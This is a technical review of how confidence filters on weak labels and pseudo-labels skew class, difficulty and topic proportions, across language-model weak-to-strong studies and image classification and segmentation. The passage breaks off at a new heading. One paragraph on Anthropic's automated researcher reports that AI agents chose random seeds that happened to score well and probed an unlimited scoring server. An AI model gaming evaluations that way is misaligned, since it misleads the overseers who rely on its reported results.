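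For the eight students in this test, selecting labels by plain confidence changed accuracy by −0.3 to +0.4 percentage points compared with random selection. Adding five solved examples to the supervisor's prompt improved the confidence signal, and the gain over random selection rose to between 0.4 and 3.2 points. Plain confidence was more useful on chess puzzles, where it beat random selection for seven of eight students.

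The trust network's advantage may come partly from the data. Its scores separated right from wrong labels almost perfectly on three of the five question sets (AUC of at least 0.996) but much less well on the other two (0.69 to 0.85). The team attributes the good transfer to the size of the MMLU training pool, about 100,000 questions. Overlap between that pool and the three sets would also produce this gap.

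Guo and Yang got better results from their entropy filter, which beat training on all the weak labels in 14 of 16 comparisons across four datasets and four pairs of models, with one tie and one loss. The gains were largest on a test of everyday ethics, in which the model judges whether someone in a short story acted acceptably. With a supervisor that was 79.0% accurate, students trained on every label reached 60.5% to 73.4% accuracy, and students trained on the filtered labels reached 76.5% to 82.0%. So a filter can help a great deal on a task with two answers, but these figures do not show whether it also skewed the students' answers.

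### The mix of answers

Guo and Yang present their labels in two ways, neither of which shows the class proportions among the retained labels. A chart shows correct and incorrect labels at each level of entropy. Accuracy falls steadily as entropy rises in all four datasets, but the chart pools the answers, so a supervisor that was reliable on "acceptable" and poor on "unacceptable" would look the same as one that was equally good at both. A grid of weak labels against true labels gives the average reliability score in each cell. The scores are highest where the two labels match, so confidence is a useful signal for every answer. But the grid doesn't give retention rates, because a cell with ten labels could have the same average as a cell with a thousand.

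The missing count matters most for the ethics task, because its two answers are real classes and a model could easily be surer of one. It also matters for a smaller test in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, which used SciQ, a science quiz that Burns and colleagues turned into yes/no items. Applying a single cut-off of 0.6 to all labels raised the accuracy of a Qwen 7B student from 87.3% to 87.7% and of a 14B student from 88.6% to 89.4%. The study reports no class shares or per-class recall for either student.

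Guo and Yang also tested a softer method that limits the skew. Instead of dropping questions, it multiplies the loss on each reply by a reliability score, which depends on how often that reply came up:

score of answer k = exp(p(k) / 0.2) ÷ (the sum of exp(p / 0.2) over all the different answers)

Reweighting can skew a balanced yes/no task by at most two to one, because a question's average weight ranges from 0.5, when the supervisor's replies split evenly, to 1, when they are unanimous. The skew reaches that limit if the supervisor is unanimous on every "yes" question and evenly split on every "no" question. In that case, a filter that keeps the most certain half of the questions would drop every "no" question. In Guo and Yang's experiments, the filter still gave better students in ten of 16 comparisons, against five for reweighting, and most of the differences were small.

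*Trust Functions* reweights classes in the loss that trains its trust network, but the classes are "correct label" and "incorrect label" rather than the answer options. In the ideal case, this multiplies the estimated odds that a label is correct by the same factor for every label, so their order doesn't change and the same n labels are kept. The reweighting doesn't balance the answers, and the paper doesn't report how the kept labels divide among the answer options.

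Even a perfect trust network would skew the mix of answers if the supervisor were more accurate on some answers than others. It would keep only correct labels, so the share of questions it kept for each true answer would equal the supervisor's accuracy on that answer. Take 1,000 four-option questions, with 250 correct answers at each letter, and a supervisor that favours A, getting 60% of the A questions right and 30% of the others. A perfect filter keeps 150 A labels and 75 for each other letter, so A rises from 25% to 40% of the set. The real network came close to keeping only correct labels. On average, 97.5% of those it kept from Qwen3 0.6B were correct. Where the cap of 2,000 labels applied, the network also chose among correct labels, which could have added a skew of its own.

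Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a theoretical reason to count how often each answer appears among the labels. They prove that, in the simplest case, a linear student trained with squared loss inherits only the part of a supervisor's error that the student can represent. In one construction, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Their theory does not deal with classes. But a steady lean towards one answer is among the easiest errors to represent, since it needs only a constant term, so a student would probably inherit it, whereas it might smooth over scattered mistakes.

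### Difficulty and topic

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* documents the change in the mix of maths questions, using 6,000 training questions from MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. As the team raised the agreement required to keep a question, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66. Counting and probability questions fell from 10.79% of the set to 4.31%, an enrichment ratio of 0.40.

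*Trust Functions* shows a steeper skew on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The table covers labels from Qwen3 1.7B. The shares are calculated from the paper's counts, and the last column gives the result of an automatic check against the reference answers.

| Difficulty band | Share of the pool | Retention rate | Share of the kept labels | Kept labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
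| 1 (easiest) | 12.2% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 76% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 30.9% | 25.5% | 61% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 65% |
| 4 | 34.8% | 3.9% | 8.9% | 16% |
| 5 (hardest) | 32.4% | 1.6% | 3.4% | 21% |

The two hardest bands make up two-thirds of the pool but only an eighth of the kept labels, and most of the labels kept from them are wrong. A quota for each difficulty band would not have helped much, because the supervisor answered few hard problems correctly. With the larger Qwen3 8B as supervisor, the easiest band made up 46.5% of the kept labels, so the skew was smaller but still large.

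The students still learned to solve hard problems despite training mostly on easy ones. The team trained them by reinforcement learning, rewarding a student when its answer matched the label, and tested them on AIME, a difficult American school competition. A Qwen3 4B student rose from 10.9% to 22.0% with the confident labels, compared with 22.9% with true labels and 19.6% with randomly chosen weak labels. The random selection probably leaned towards easy problems as well, because the team gave each difficulty band a quota based on how well the model did on that band, to make the selection more stable.

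### Fewer questions or easier ones

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* found that students' test accuracy fell when the filter became too strict. Llama 3 8B taught Llama 3 70B, and a 7B DeepSeek model taught a 67B one, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

| Agreement required | Llama 3, MATH | Llama 3, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K |
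|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2% | 75.2% | 16.8% | 62.4% |
| 30% | 27.2% | 79.4% | 21.2% | 68.7% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 79.0% | 17.6% | 69.7% |
| 70% | 34.4% | 80.3% | 16.4% | 71.1% |
| 90% | 32.6% | 80.1% | 12.0% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 22.6% | 78.2% | not reported | 67.6% |
| *Supervisor* | 23.8% | 74.8% | 11.4% | 48.4% |
| *Student with true labels* | 33.2% | 80.4% | 19.6% | 75.7% |

Label accuracy rose with each increase in the confidence cut-off, but student accuracy peaked and then fell. On MATH, a Llama student trained only on unanimous labels did worse than its supervisor. The best cut-off depended on the models. It was 70% for Llama 3 on MATH and 30% for DeepSeek, whose supervisor could solve only 11.4% of the test. The MATH test has 500 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about two points, and the exact cut-off at which accuracy peaks is uncertain. The fall in student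 accuracy from 34.4% to 22.6% is much too large to be noise.

The team attributes the drop in accuracy to the filter removing hard questions and minor topics. That explanation fits the smaller drop on GSM8K, where the problems are more alike and a filter removes less variety. But a stricter filter also leaves fewer questions, and the study has no control trained on a random sample of the same size. It also reports accuracy only for the whole test, so it doesn't show whether the students got worse on counting and probability.

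*Trust Functions* tests the effect of difficulty more cleanly on chess puzzles, which are rated for difficulty. The trust network tends to select low-rated puzzles. To isolate the effect of this tendency, the team drew puzzles at random but kept the network's proportions at each rating, which left the labels about as accurate as in a random sample. Every student trained on 50,000 puzzles. The easier mix raised accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8% for the 1.7B student and from 27.0% to 29.7% for the 4B student, but lowered it from 33.7% to 32.7% for the 8B student and from 38.1% to 35.9% for the 14B student.

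A skew towards easy questions can therefore help a weak student and hurt a strong one, even when the number of examples is the same. This is a drawback for weak-to-strong training, where the student is meant to be stronger than its supervisor. The harm was modest, though, and the trust network's other advantages more than made up for it, as the 14B student reached 44.1% when trained on the network's own selection. Much of that benefit came from the choice of puzzles. Trained with true labels instead of weak ones, the student scored 43.6% using the selected puzzles and 39.9% using a random sample.

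### Bringing back the discarded questions

A per-class quota forces a filter to accept less certain labels for the classes it neglects. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* instead gets better labels for the discarded questions, in four steps:

1. Filter the supervisor's labels by agreement and fine-tune the strong model on those that pass.
2. Have this first student answer the discarded questions several times each.
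3. Keep its answers where they agree often enough, using a second cut-off.
4. Add them to the first set and fine-tune the original strong model again on the combined set.

The method works only if the first student is better than its supervisor, which it was at most cut-offs. With a 70% cut-off on MATH, for example, the Llama student scored 34.4% and its supervisor 23.8%. The team reports that the combined set was close to the original in difficulty and topic, and that some minor topics recovered. The second filter is still a confidence filter, so questions that are hard for the first student remain under-represented.

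The best combination of cut-offs for Llama 3 on MATH, 70% and then 80%, raised accuracy from 34.4% to 35.2%. On GSM8K the best result rose from 80.3% to 81.5%. The team describes the improvement as consistent across cut-offs, but its detailed results support that only for GSM8K, where the second stage beat the first in 28 of the 32 combinations. On MATH, which has the wide range of topics and levels that the method is meant to restore, it did so in 12 of 28. Choosing the best combinations by their scores on the test questions also inflates the best results.

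Restoring the mix without checking the labels did not help on GSM8K. Adding all the first student's answers to the discarded questions to the training data, with no second filter, lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points at three of the four first-stage cut-offs and left it unchanged at the other. A third round, in which the second student relabelled the remaining questions, raised DeepSeek's best score across several cut-offs from 72.9% to 73.8% on GSM8K and from 21.8% to 22.4% on MATH.

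### Anthropic's yes/no tasks

Anthropic tested confident-label training on three yes/no tasks in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). The tasks were to judge which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a maths solution was correct, and whether a piece of code was correct. The study used teams of Anthropic's Claude agents to look for better weak-to-strong methods, and compared them with baselines that people had tuned by hand. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B and the student was Qwen3 4B.

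Wen and colleagues included training on confident weak labels among their hand-tuned baselines, but they do not describe its cut-off or say whether it had a quota for each class. They report a PGR of around 0.2 for most baselines. On the chat task, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached 0.23, so the confident-label baseline scored no higher.

The coding data had equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so a model could not score well by guessing that programs for hard problems are wrong. Wen and colleagues mention no such balancing for the other two tasks. A confidence filter could undo the balance in the coding data. If the supervisor is surest that easy programs are correct and hard ones are incorrect, difficulty could predict the label almost perfectly in the filtered data, and this would be hard to spot because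 the overall split could still be 50/50. A quota for each combination of label and difficulty would prevent this, but a quota for each label alone would not.

Several of the agents' methods also select labels or change their weight, and three of them deal with the side effects of filtering in different ways:

- "Overlap Density" scores labels partly by how well they fit the student's own internal representation of the data, then keeps the top half with the classes balanced. It prefers moderately confident labels, ideally around 0.89, on the grounds that the most confident ones may reflect shortcuts. Its PGR was 0.75.
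- "MDL Curriculum" trains on the most confident half first and then on all the data at a lower learning rate, so the skew affects only the first phase. Its PGR was 0.68.
- "EM Posterior" discards nothing. It estimates how often the supervisor answers "yes" in each class, and uses these rates to correct each label. Its PGR was 0.78.

The last method corrects directly for error rates that differ by class. Suppose a supervisor answers "yes" on 90% of true "yes" items and 40% of true "no" items. For an item that the strong model rates at 50:50 before training, a "yes" label raises the probability of "yes" only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) = 69%, while a "no" label lowers it to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6) = 14%. The answer that the supervisor gives less often is therefore stronger evidence. The agents' version lets the two rates vary from item to item, depending on features such as the supervisor's confidence and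 whether the strong model agrees, and then re-estimates them twice using the student's predictions.

These scores are probably too high. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, and Wen and colleagues say that the test set was in effect a validation set. They also caught agents choosing random seeds that happened to score well. The published account doesn't separate the effect of the class balancing in "Overlap Density" from that of the other steps. When the team tried "EM Posterior" on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data on chat preferences, the method gained half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute the small gain to the base model, whose own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels.

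## Long-tailed image data: rare classes that are labelled well but seldom kept

Image classification studies report the per-class counts that the language-model studies leave out. Researchers test semi-supervised image classifiers on "long-tailed" data, in which a few classes have most of the images and the rest have progressively fewer, down to a handful. Usually the same network is both weak supervisor and strong student, and it is trained on labels it produced earlier in training.

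### The standard experiment

Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CReST*, started from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. They discarded images until class sizes fell steadily from 5,000 in the largest class to 50 in the smallest, an imbalance ratio of 100. They kept the labels of a random tenth of the images, about five of them in the rarest class, and treated the other 11,000 or so as unlabelled. The test set still had 1,000 images of each class.

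The main base method was FixMatch (2020). The network first classifies a slightly altered copy of each unlabelled image, such as a flipped one. If the highest class probability reaches a fixed high threshold, the predicted class becomes a hard pseudo-label, and the network trains to predict that class for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The current version of the network generates new pseudo-labels at every training step.

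On a balanced test, a student can lose accuracy both from the pool's own 100:1 imbalance and from any imbalance the pseudo-labels add. *Keep It on a Leash* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) isolated the first effect by training a network on true labels for every image in a similar pool. The network scored 79.1% with ordinary training and 85.9% with a loss that corrects for the class shares. The pool's imbalance can therefore lower a student's accuracy by nearly seven points even when every label is correct.

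### High precision, low recall

The FixMatch network that Wei and colleagues trained correctly labelled 98.5% and 99.7% of the test images in the two most common classes, but only 8.4% of those in the rarest. Its rare-class labels were nearly always correct, with a precision (the share of the labels for a class that are correct) of 97.7% for the rarest class and 98.3% for the second rarest. Each class had 1,000 test images, so the network put 86 images in the rarest class, 84 of them correctly. Those 86 images were 0.9% of its predictions, while the class made up 10% of the test set.

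These figures describe the network's top predictions before any threshold is applied. The network lost most images of the rarest class by giving them another class's label, and a threshold can only add to that loss. A threshold can also make the common classes look larger, because it keeps rare-class images that the network confidently assigns to a common class.

The precision figures are somewhat too high for the rare classes because they come from the balanced test set. The unlabelled pool has about 45 images of the rarest class, and FixMatch found 22% of them, or ten. If it mislabelled the 11,000 other images at its test-set rate of two in 9,000, it would add two or three wrong ones, for a precision of about 80%, which is still high enough for the labels to be worth using.

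### How the skew grows over repeated rounds

A student that has learned a skewed prior produces worse labels for the next round. Suppose students label the pool from the four-group example with a threshold of 0.9. A student with the right prior assigns 95% confidence to both the 4,000 clearest "yes" items and the 4,000 clearest "no" items, so the filter keeps them all. The student with the 3:1 prior assigns 98% to the clearest "yes" items but only 86% to the clearest "no" items, so the filter keeps 4,000 "yes" labels and drops every "no" label. Real items are spread more evenly than these four groups, so a real class would shrink over several rounds instead of disappearing in one.

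Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, measured this growth on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 150, where the pseudo-labels had a ratio of 1,046. The rarest class had 20 unlabelled images and received only three or four labels. They found that networks trained this way often did worse on rare classes than a network trained on the labelled images alone. The ratio of 1,046 comes from MixMatch, an earlier method that uses soft labels and has no threshold, so the growth does not depend on a filter.

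Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, tracked step by step how pseudo-labels change a network's predictions on handwritten digits. With balanced classes, correct pseudo-labels gradually raised the probability of the right answer for a test image, and wrong ones lowered it. With long-tailed classes, the network drifted towards the most common digit whether the pseudo-labels were right or wrong. They conclude that the imbalance passes from the labelled images into the classifier and then into the pseudo-labels, which feed it back into the classifier.

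Wei and colleagues also retrained the network from scratch over many rounds, adding every pseudo-labelled image to the labelled set each time, but accuracy did not improve. Much of the damage probably happens within the first round, since FixMatch relabels its images at every step.

### CReST: adding rare labels more often

The remedy that Wei and colleagues propose, class-rebalancing self-training or CReST, keeps the rounds but adds only some of the pseudo-labels. It orders the L classes from commonest to rarest and adds this share of the labels for class l, taking the most confident first:

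share of class l = (N(L+1−l) ÷ N(1))^α

N(l) is the number of labelled images in class l, so the share of labels kept for the most common class depends on the size of the rarest, and vice versa. The exponent α sets how strongly the shares differ between classes. With α = 0 every label is kept, and with the chosen value of 1/3 all the labels are kept for the rarest class and 22% for the most common. The table gives the class sizes and shares calculated from the formulas, and the recall that Wei and colleagues report on the balanced test set for one split of the data. CReST+ is a variant that also uses distribution alignment, which the next part explains.

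| Class, commonest first | Images | Share of labels added | Recall, FixMatch | Recall, CReST | Recall, CReST+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 22% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 2,997 | 26% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 1,797 | 30% | 90.0% | 88.8% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 1,077 | 36% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| 5 | 646 | 43% | 85.0% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 387 | 51% | 47.6% | 59.7% | 69.2% |
| 7 | 232 | 60% | 69.9% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
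| 8 | 139 | 71% | 59.0% | 61.2% | 67.9% |
| 9 | 83 | 84% | 8.9% | 47.0% | 60.3% |
| 10 | 50 | 100% | 7.2% | 47.9% | 70.8% |
| *Average* | | | 64.9% | 75.0% | 79.6% |

CReST lost about a point on each of the four most common classes and gained about 40 points on each of the two rarest, but it needs several rounds to do so. Even with perfect labels, the shares it keeps of each class would reduce the training set's imbalance only from 100:1 to about 29:1. In the first round the network finds only about ten images of the rarest class, which leaves the ratio above 80:1, but the supervisor in each later round finds more.

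Correcting too strongly reverses the skew. With α = 1, recall on the rarest class rose from 55.0% to 71.1% after the tenth round, but seven of the other nine classes got much worse and overall accuracy fell by 3.0 points. Results also depend on the base method. With MixMatch, CReST raised accuracy only from 60.4% to 60.5% over three rounds, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the short schedule.

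### Distribution alignment

CReST changes which labels enter the training set and leaves the labels themselves alone. Distribution alignment changes the probabilities before anyone selects from them. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, brought it into modern semi-supervised learning from a 1992 paper by Bridle and colleagues, who wanted a classifier to be "fair", meaning that it should use every class equally often on average. Berthelot and colleagues replaced equal use with a target prior p(y), which they estimated from the labelled images. They also kept a running average of the network's predictions on unlabelled images over the last 128 batches, p̃(y). For an unlabelled image with predicted probabilities q, the aligned label is

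q̃ = Normalize(q × p(y) ÷ p̃(y))

where Normalize divides by the sum, so that the probabilities add up to one again. This is the formula of Saerens and colleagues with the network's average prediction in place of the old prior.

Suppose the supervisor in the 10,000-item example gives "yes" an average probability of 0.56, and the target split is 50:50. Alignment multiplies each "yes" probability by 0.5 ÷ 0.56 = 0.893 and each "no" probability by 0.5 ÷ 0.44 = 1.136.

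- A "no" at 0.88 becomes 1.000, and its "yes" probability of 0.12 becomes 0.107. Dividing by their sum gives "no" a probability of 0.903, which passes the 0.9 threshold.
- A "yes" at 0.91 becomes 0.8125, and its "no" probability of 0.09 becomes 0.102. Dividing by their sum gives "yes" a probability of 0.888, which fails.

Alignment has the same effect as class-specific thresholds of about 0.876 for "no" and 0.920 for "yes", derived from the average prediction. It also changes some labels, such as turning an item that the supervisor rated at 0.55 for "yes" into a "no".

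Alignment also prevents the collapse in the four-group example. The student with the 3:1 prior gives "yes" an average probability of 0.59. After alignment to 50:50, confidence rises from 86% to just over 90% on the clearest "no" items and falls from 98% to 97.5% on the clearest "yes" items, so the filter keeps both groups.

However, alignment corrects only a skewed average probability, and a filter can skew the mix of kept labels even when that average is balanced. In the 10,000-item example, 80% of the "yes" labels and 80% of the "no" labels are correct. A calibrated supervisor would therefore have a mean confidence of 0.8 on both, and its average probability of "yes" would be 0.5. Alignment to 50:50 would change nothing, and the kept labels would still be split 3:1. An average of 0.56 means that the supervisor is overconfident on "yes", underconfident on "no", or both. The skew that remains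 after alignment comes from real differences in difficulty, and removing it takes a quota or a separate cut-off for each class.

In CReST+, Wei and colleagues soften the target class mix by raising each class's share of the labelled data to a power t and normalising. With t = 1 the target is the labelled mix, with t = 0 all classes are equal, and with t = 0.5 an imbalance of 100:1 becomes 10:1. They lower t from 1 to 0.5 over the rounds, because a strongly balanced target in early rounds forces wrong labels into the rare classes and lowers their precision. On the standard data, FixMatch scored 67.3%, alignment to the labelled mix 69.7%, alignment with t = 0.5 73.6%, CReST 74.8% and CReST+ 78.1%. Adding logit adjustment, a form of prior reweighting that shifts the network's outputs according to the class shares, raised CReST+ to 81.2%.

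CReST+ also outperformed FixMatch on the larger ImageNet127 dataset, which groups over a million photographs into 127 classes of naturally uneven size. With a tenth of the labels, FixMatch reached an average recall of 65.8% and CReST+ reached 73.7%, close to the 75.8% of a network trained on all the labels.

### DARP: matching the target exactly

One pass of alignment does not quite reach its target, because normalising each item afterwards changes the average again. Suppose half of the items have a probability of 0.87 for "yes" and the other half 0.25, which gives the average of 0.56. After alignment, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.21, and their average is 0.52.

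Kim and colleagues' method, distribution aligning refinery of pseudo-labels (DARP), closes that gap by solving an optimisation problem. It looks for new label probabilities whose totals match the target number of images in each class, while changing the original probabilities as little as possible. It measures change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and weights each image's change by 1 ÷ entropy, which penalises changes to confident labels more heavily. DARP solves the problem by alternately scaling each class to reach its target total and scaling each image's probabilities to add up to one, and ten steps were enough in practice. In the example, DARP moves the items from 0.87 to 0.83 and from 0.25 to 0.17, which gives an average of 0.50 and changes the less certain items more.

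Before these steps, DARP keeps a class's probability only for the images that score highest on it, twice as many as the class's target number, and sets it to zero for the rest. This stops a common class from having a small probability on thousands of images that do not belong to it.

When the labelled and unlabelled images had the same class mix, with an imbalance ratio of 100, DARP raised FixMatch's accuracy from 71.5% to 75.5%. On the same data, Wei and colleagues got 75.7% with CReST and 77.4% with CReST+. DARP adds at most 20% to the running time, whereas CReST retrains the network several times.

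### When the unlabelled images have a different mix

All the methods so far take their target class proportions from the labelled images, but the proportions in the unlabelled pool may be different. For instance, someone may have deliberately collected labelled examples of each class, or gathered the unlabelled images later and elsewhere.

Duan, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *RDA*, tested alignment with a wrong target. They used 100 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 80 of them from one class, and a balanced unlabelled pool. FixMatch alone scored 71.6%, but aligning it to the class mix of the labelled images lowered its score to 34.2%. With 40 of the 100 labels in one class, FixMatch alone was hardly affected by the imbalance, at 93.0%, but alignment lowered its score to 56.8%.

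Such a large drop follows from the formula. If the network's average prediction is 10% for each class, and the other 20 labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, at 2.2% each, alignment multiplies the common class's probability by 8 and every other class's by 0.22. An image that the network rates at 95% for a rare class and 5% for the common class ends up at 65% for the common class.

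To avoid this, Kim and colleagues estimate how many images of each class the pool contains. They take a calculation that Saerens and colleagues describe and extend it to many classes. It uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. They hold out ten labelled images per class, train a separate classifier on the rest, and fill in the matrix from its predictions on the held-out images. Multiplying the inverse of the matrix by the classifier's total predictions on the pool gives the estimated class sizes.

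Rates estimated from ten images per class are rough, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points for a rate of 80%. In the most uneven labelled sets, the rarest class had only 10 to 15 labelled images, so the separate classifier had at most five to learn from. Even so, the estimate made a large difference. In these tests, a network trained only on the labelled images, which had an imbalance ratio of 100, scored 58.8%.

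| Method | Unlabelled images balanced | Unlabelled ratio 50 | Unlabelled ratio 100, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 68.9% | 73.9% | 65.5% |
| FixMatch with DARP | 85.4% | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| ReMixMatch aligned to the labelled mix | 48.3% | 75.1% | 49.0% |
| ReMixMatch aligned to the estimated mix | 85.0% | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| ReMixMatch with the estimated mix and DARP | 89.7% | 77.4% | 80.1% |

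In the last column, the classes that are rare among the labelled images are common in the unlabelled pool. Aligning to the labelled mix did worse there, and on the balanced pool, than ignoring the unlabelled images. When both sets had a similar class mix, the choice of alignment target hardly mattered.

The estimate assumes label shift, which holds in these experiments because both sets are drawn at random from the same ten classes. It may not hold in a real project, where the labelled images could be easier than the pool.

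Later work estimated the pool's class mix during training. *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025) does this in a separate first stage, then passes the estimate to existing methods that use logit adjustment. SimPro estimates the mix by counting the high-confidence pseudo-labels in each class. Hou and colleagues found that this estimate fails when the pool's mix differs strongly from the labelled one. Counting the labels that pass a filter gives the retained prior, so the 10,000-item pool would appear to be 75% "yes".

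### Methods that do not estimate the mix

Duan and colleagues' reciprocal distribution alignment (RDA) trains two classifiers on top of one network, without a target prior or a confidence threshold. The first predicts an image's class, and the second predicts a class that the image does not belong to, learning from labels drawn at random from the wrong classes. Subtracting the second classifier's probabilities from one and normalising converts them to ordinary class probabilities. RDA then aligns each classifier's average prediction to the converted average of the other.

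On the set with 80 labels in one class, RDA scored 79.0% and FixMatch scored 71.6%. In the tests that Kim and colleagues designed, RDA scored 93.4% with a balanced pool, 79.8% with a ratio of 50 and 79.3% with the reversed order, each well above FixMatch with DARP.

RDA is biased towards an even class mix. If the second classifier learns its random wrong labels well, the converted average for a class is (n − 2 + d) ÷ (n − 1)², where d is the class's average share and n is the number of classes. With ten classes, a class with an 80% share gets a target of 10.9%, and a class that never appears gets 9.9%. RDA then in effect aligns to a nearly balanced mix, which is consistent with its largest gains being on balanced pools. With two classes, as in a yes/no task, the formula gives d, so each classifier would align to the other's average. RDA would not remove a lean towards "yes" that both had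 learned.

Hou and colleagues' controllable pseudo-label generation (CPG) instead accepts whatever class mix the filter produces and corrects for it in the loss. After 30 epochs (passes through the data) on labelled images, CPG starts adding an unlabelled image to the training set when the network gives the same label, with high confidence, to both a mild and a strong distortion of it. CPG counts the labels in this growing set to get the class shares π. During training, it adds the logarithm of π to the network's outputs, which raises the scores of common classes so that the network does not need to learn this advantage. CPG omits the term when it predicts labels for new images.

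In the 10,000-item example, the counted shares would be 75:25. An item equally likely to be either answer would come out as 75:25 during training and 50:50 afterwards. Like the other corrections based on class shares, CPG assumes label shift. It also counts wrong pseudo-labels as correct.

The table gives Hou and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 in both sets. Each of the first two rows shows the best score in each column from three competing methods. The methods "built for mismatch" are ACR, SimPro and CDMAD.

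| Method | Arbitrary pool mix | Reversed pool mix | Same mix as labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plain semi-supervised method | 66.1% | 68.9% | 72.8% |
| Best method built for mismatch | 65.8% | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| CPG | 82.1% | 82.4% | 76.9% |
| True labels for all images, corrected loss | 87.0% | 86.8% | 85.9% |

When the class mixes differ, CPG closes most of the gap to training on true labels, while older methods built for that problem do no better than plain ones. In ablation tests, the cycle of filtering, counting and correcting accounted for 14.4 points of CPG's gain on the arbitrary mix, but added only 0.9 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and far fewer images of each. CPG beat the best competitor by 3.1 points over all the settings tried on CIFAR-100, and by 2.6 points on photographs of food.

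Cheng and colleagues report a very different ranking. Their comparison includes CDMAD, which estimates a network's learned class prior from its prediction on a single-colour image. The image has no features of any class, so the prediction should reflect only the network's overall bias, which CDMAD subtracts from every other prediction. Cheng and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the prediction on such an image matches the training set's class mix, and they confirm this on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Their own method, DyTrim, uses the same prediction to decide how many labelled images of each class to skip in each epoch. If the network gives a class 40% probability on the single-colour image, DyTrim skips the 40% of that class's labelled images that the network already fits best.

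With a labelled ratio of 100 and an unknown pool ratio of 50, FixMatch scored 73.9%, CDMAD 85.7%, CPE (which trains several classifiers for different possible mixes) 86.2% and DyTrim 86.4%. With a pool ratio of 150, the scores were 69.6%, 82.3%, 82.4% and 83.8%. CDMAD, CPE and DyTrim are within two points of each other at both pool ratios, and at the lower one the difference between CPE and DyTrim is smaller than the variation between runs.

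CDMAD beats FixMatch by about 12 points in Cheng and colleagues' tests but trails it by nearly four in Hou and colleagues' tests with matching class mixes. Hou and colleagues used 400 labelled images of the most common class and about four of the rarest, compared with 1,500 and 15 in the earlier protocol that Cheng and colleagues follow. They also reran every competing method in one shared codebase. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Neither team's results include both CPG and DyTrim.

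All these methods assume that every unlabelled image belongs to one of the known classes. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) notes that DARP, CReST, CPE and similar methods perform poorly when the pool contains images from unknown classes. A target mix covers only the known classes. DARP, for example, has to divide every image among them, so an image from an unknown class may end up in whichever class is short of labels.

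## Street scenes: a separate threshold for each class

Class sizes differ most in semantic segmentation, where every pixel is an example. In photographs taken from a car, road, buildings and sky fill most of the frame, while poles cover few pixels even when they appear often. In ACDC, a set of driving scenes in bad weather, riders make up 0.02% of the pixels. True labels are also slow to produce. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation via Class-Balanced Self-Training* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2018) puts the time needed to label one image from Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs, at about 90 minutes.

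Researchers score each class by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to the class divided by the number that either belong to the class or receive its label. The mean IoU averages these scores over the classes, so poles count as much as road.

A single threshold can exclude small classes almost completely. Suppose that road covers 35% of all pixels, that the network has a confidence of 1 on four-fifths of the road pixels, and that the filter keeps the most confident 20% of all pixels. Road pixels with a confidence of 1 then make up 28% of all pixels, which is more than the filter keeps. The threshold is therefore 1, and a pole pixel with a confidence of 0.95 is discarded.

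### Keeping the same fraction of each class

Zou and colleagues wanted to use a network trained on labelled video game frames to label real photographs of streets. In each round, the network labels the photographs, a filter keeps the most confident labels, and the network trains on these together with the labelled game frames. The plain version of the filter ranks all pixels together and keeps the top 20% in the first round, then five percentage points more in each later round, up to 50%.

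A single confidence threshold favours classes that look alike in the source and target scenes. Zou and colleagues give the example of buildings and plants, which vary from country to country, while vehicles and traffic lights vary little. The network is therefore more confident about vehicles, and plain self-training keeps adding vehicle labels to its training data at the expense of harder classes.

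Class-balanced self-training ranks pixels from most to least confident within each predicted class. The probability 20% of the way down each ranking becomes that class's cut-off, which might be 0.99 for road and 0.40 for pole. The method divides each of a pixel's class probabilities by that class's cut-off and gives the pixel the label with the highest result, provided it is above 1. A pixel rated 55% road and 42% pole scores 0.56 for road and 1.05 for pole, so it is labelled pole. The cut-offs therefore change some labels as well as selecting which to keep, much as a prior correction would, and the fraction kept from each class can differ from 20%.

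Keeping an equal fraction of each class removes the skew that the filter adds, because equal retention rates cancel in the formula for the retained prior. It does not remove any skew in the supervisor's own labels. If the network labels a third of the pole pixels "building", poles are still under-represented after the filter. *Re-distributing Biased Pseudo Labels for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (He, Yang and Qi, 2021) makes this objection to class-balanced self-training. According to *Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2025), networks adapted to new scenes still often develop a class bias, and self-training makes it worse.

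### Three kinds of quota

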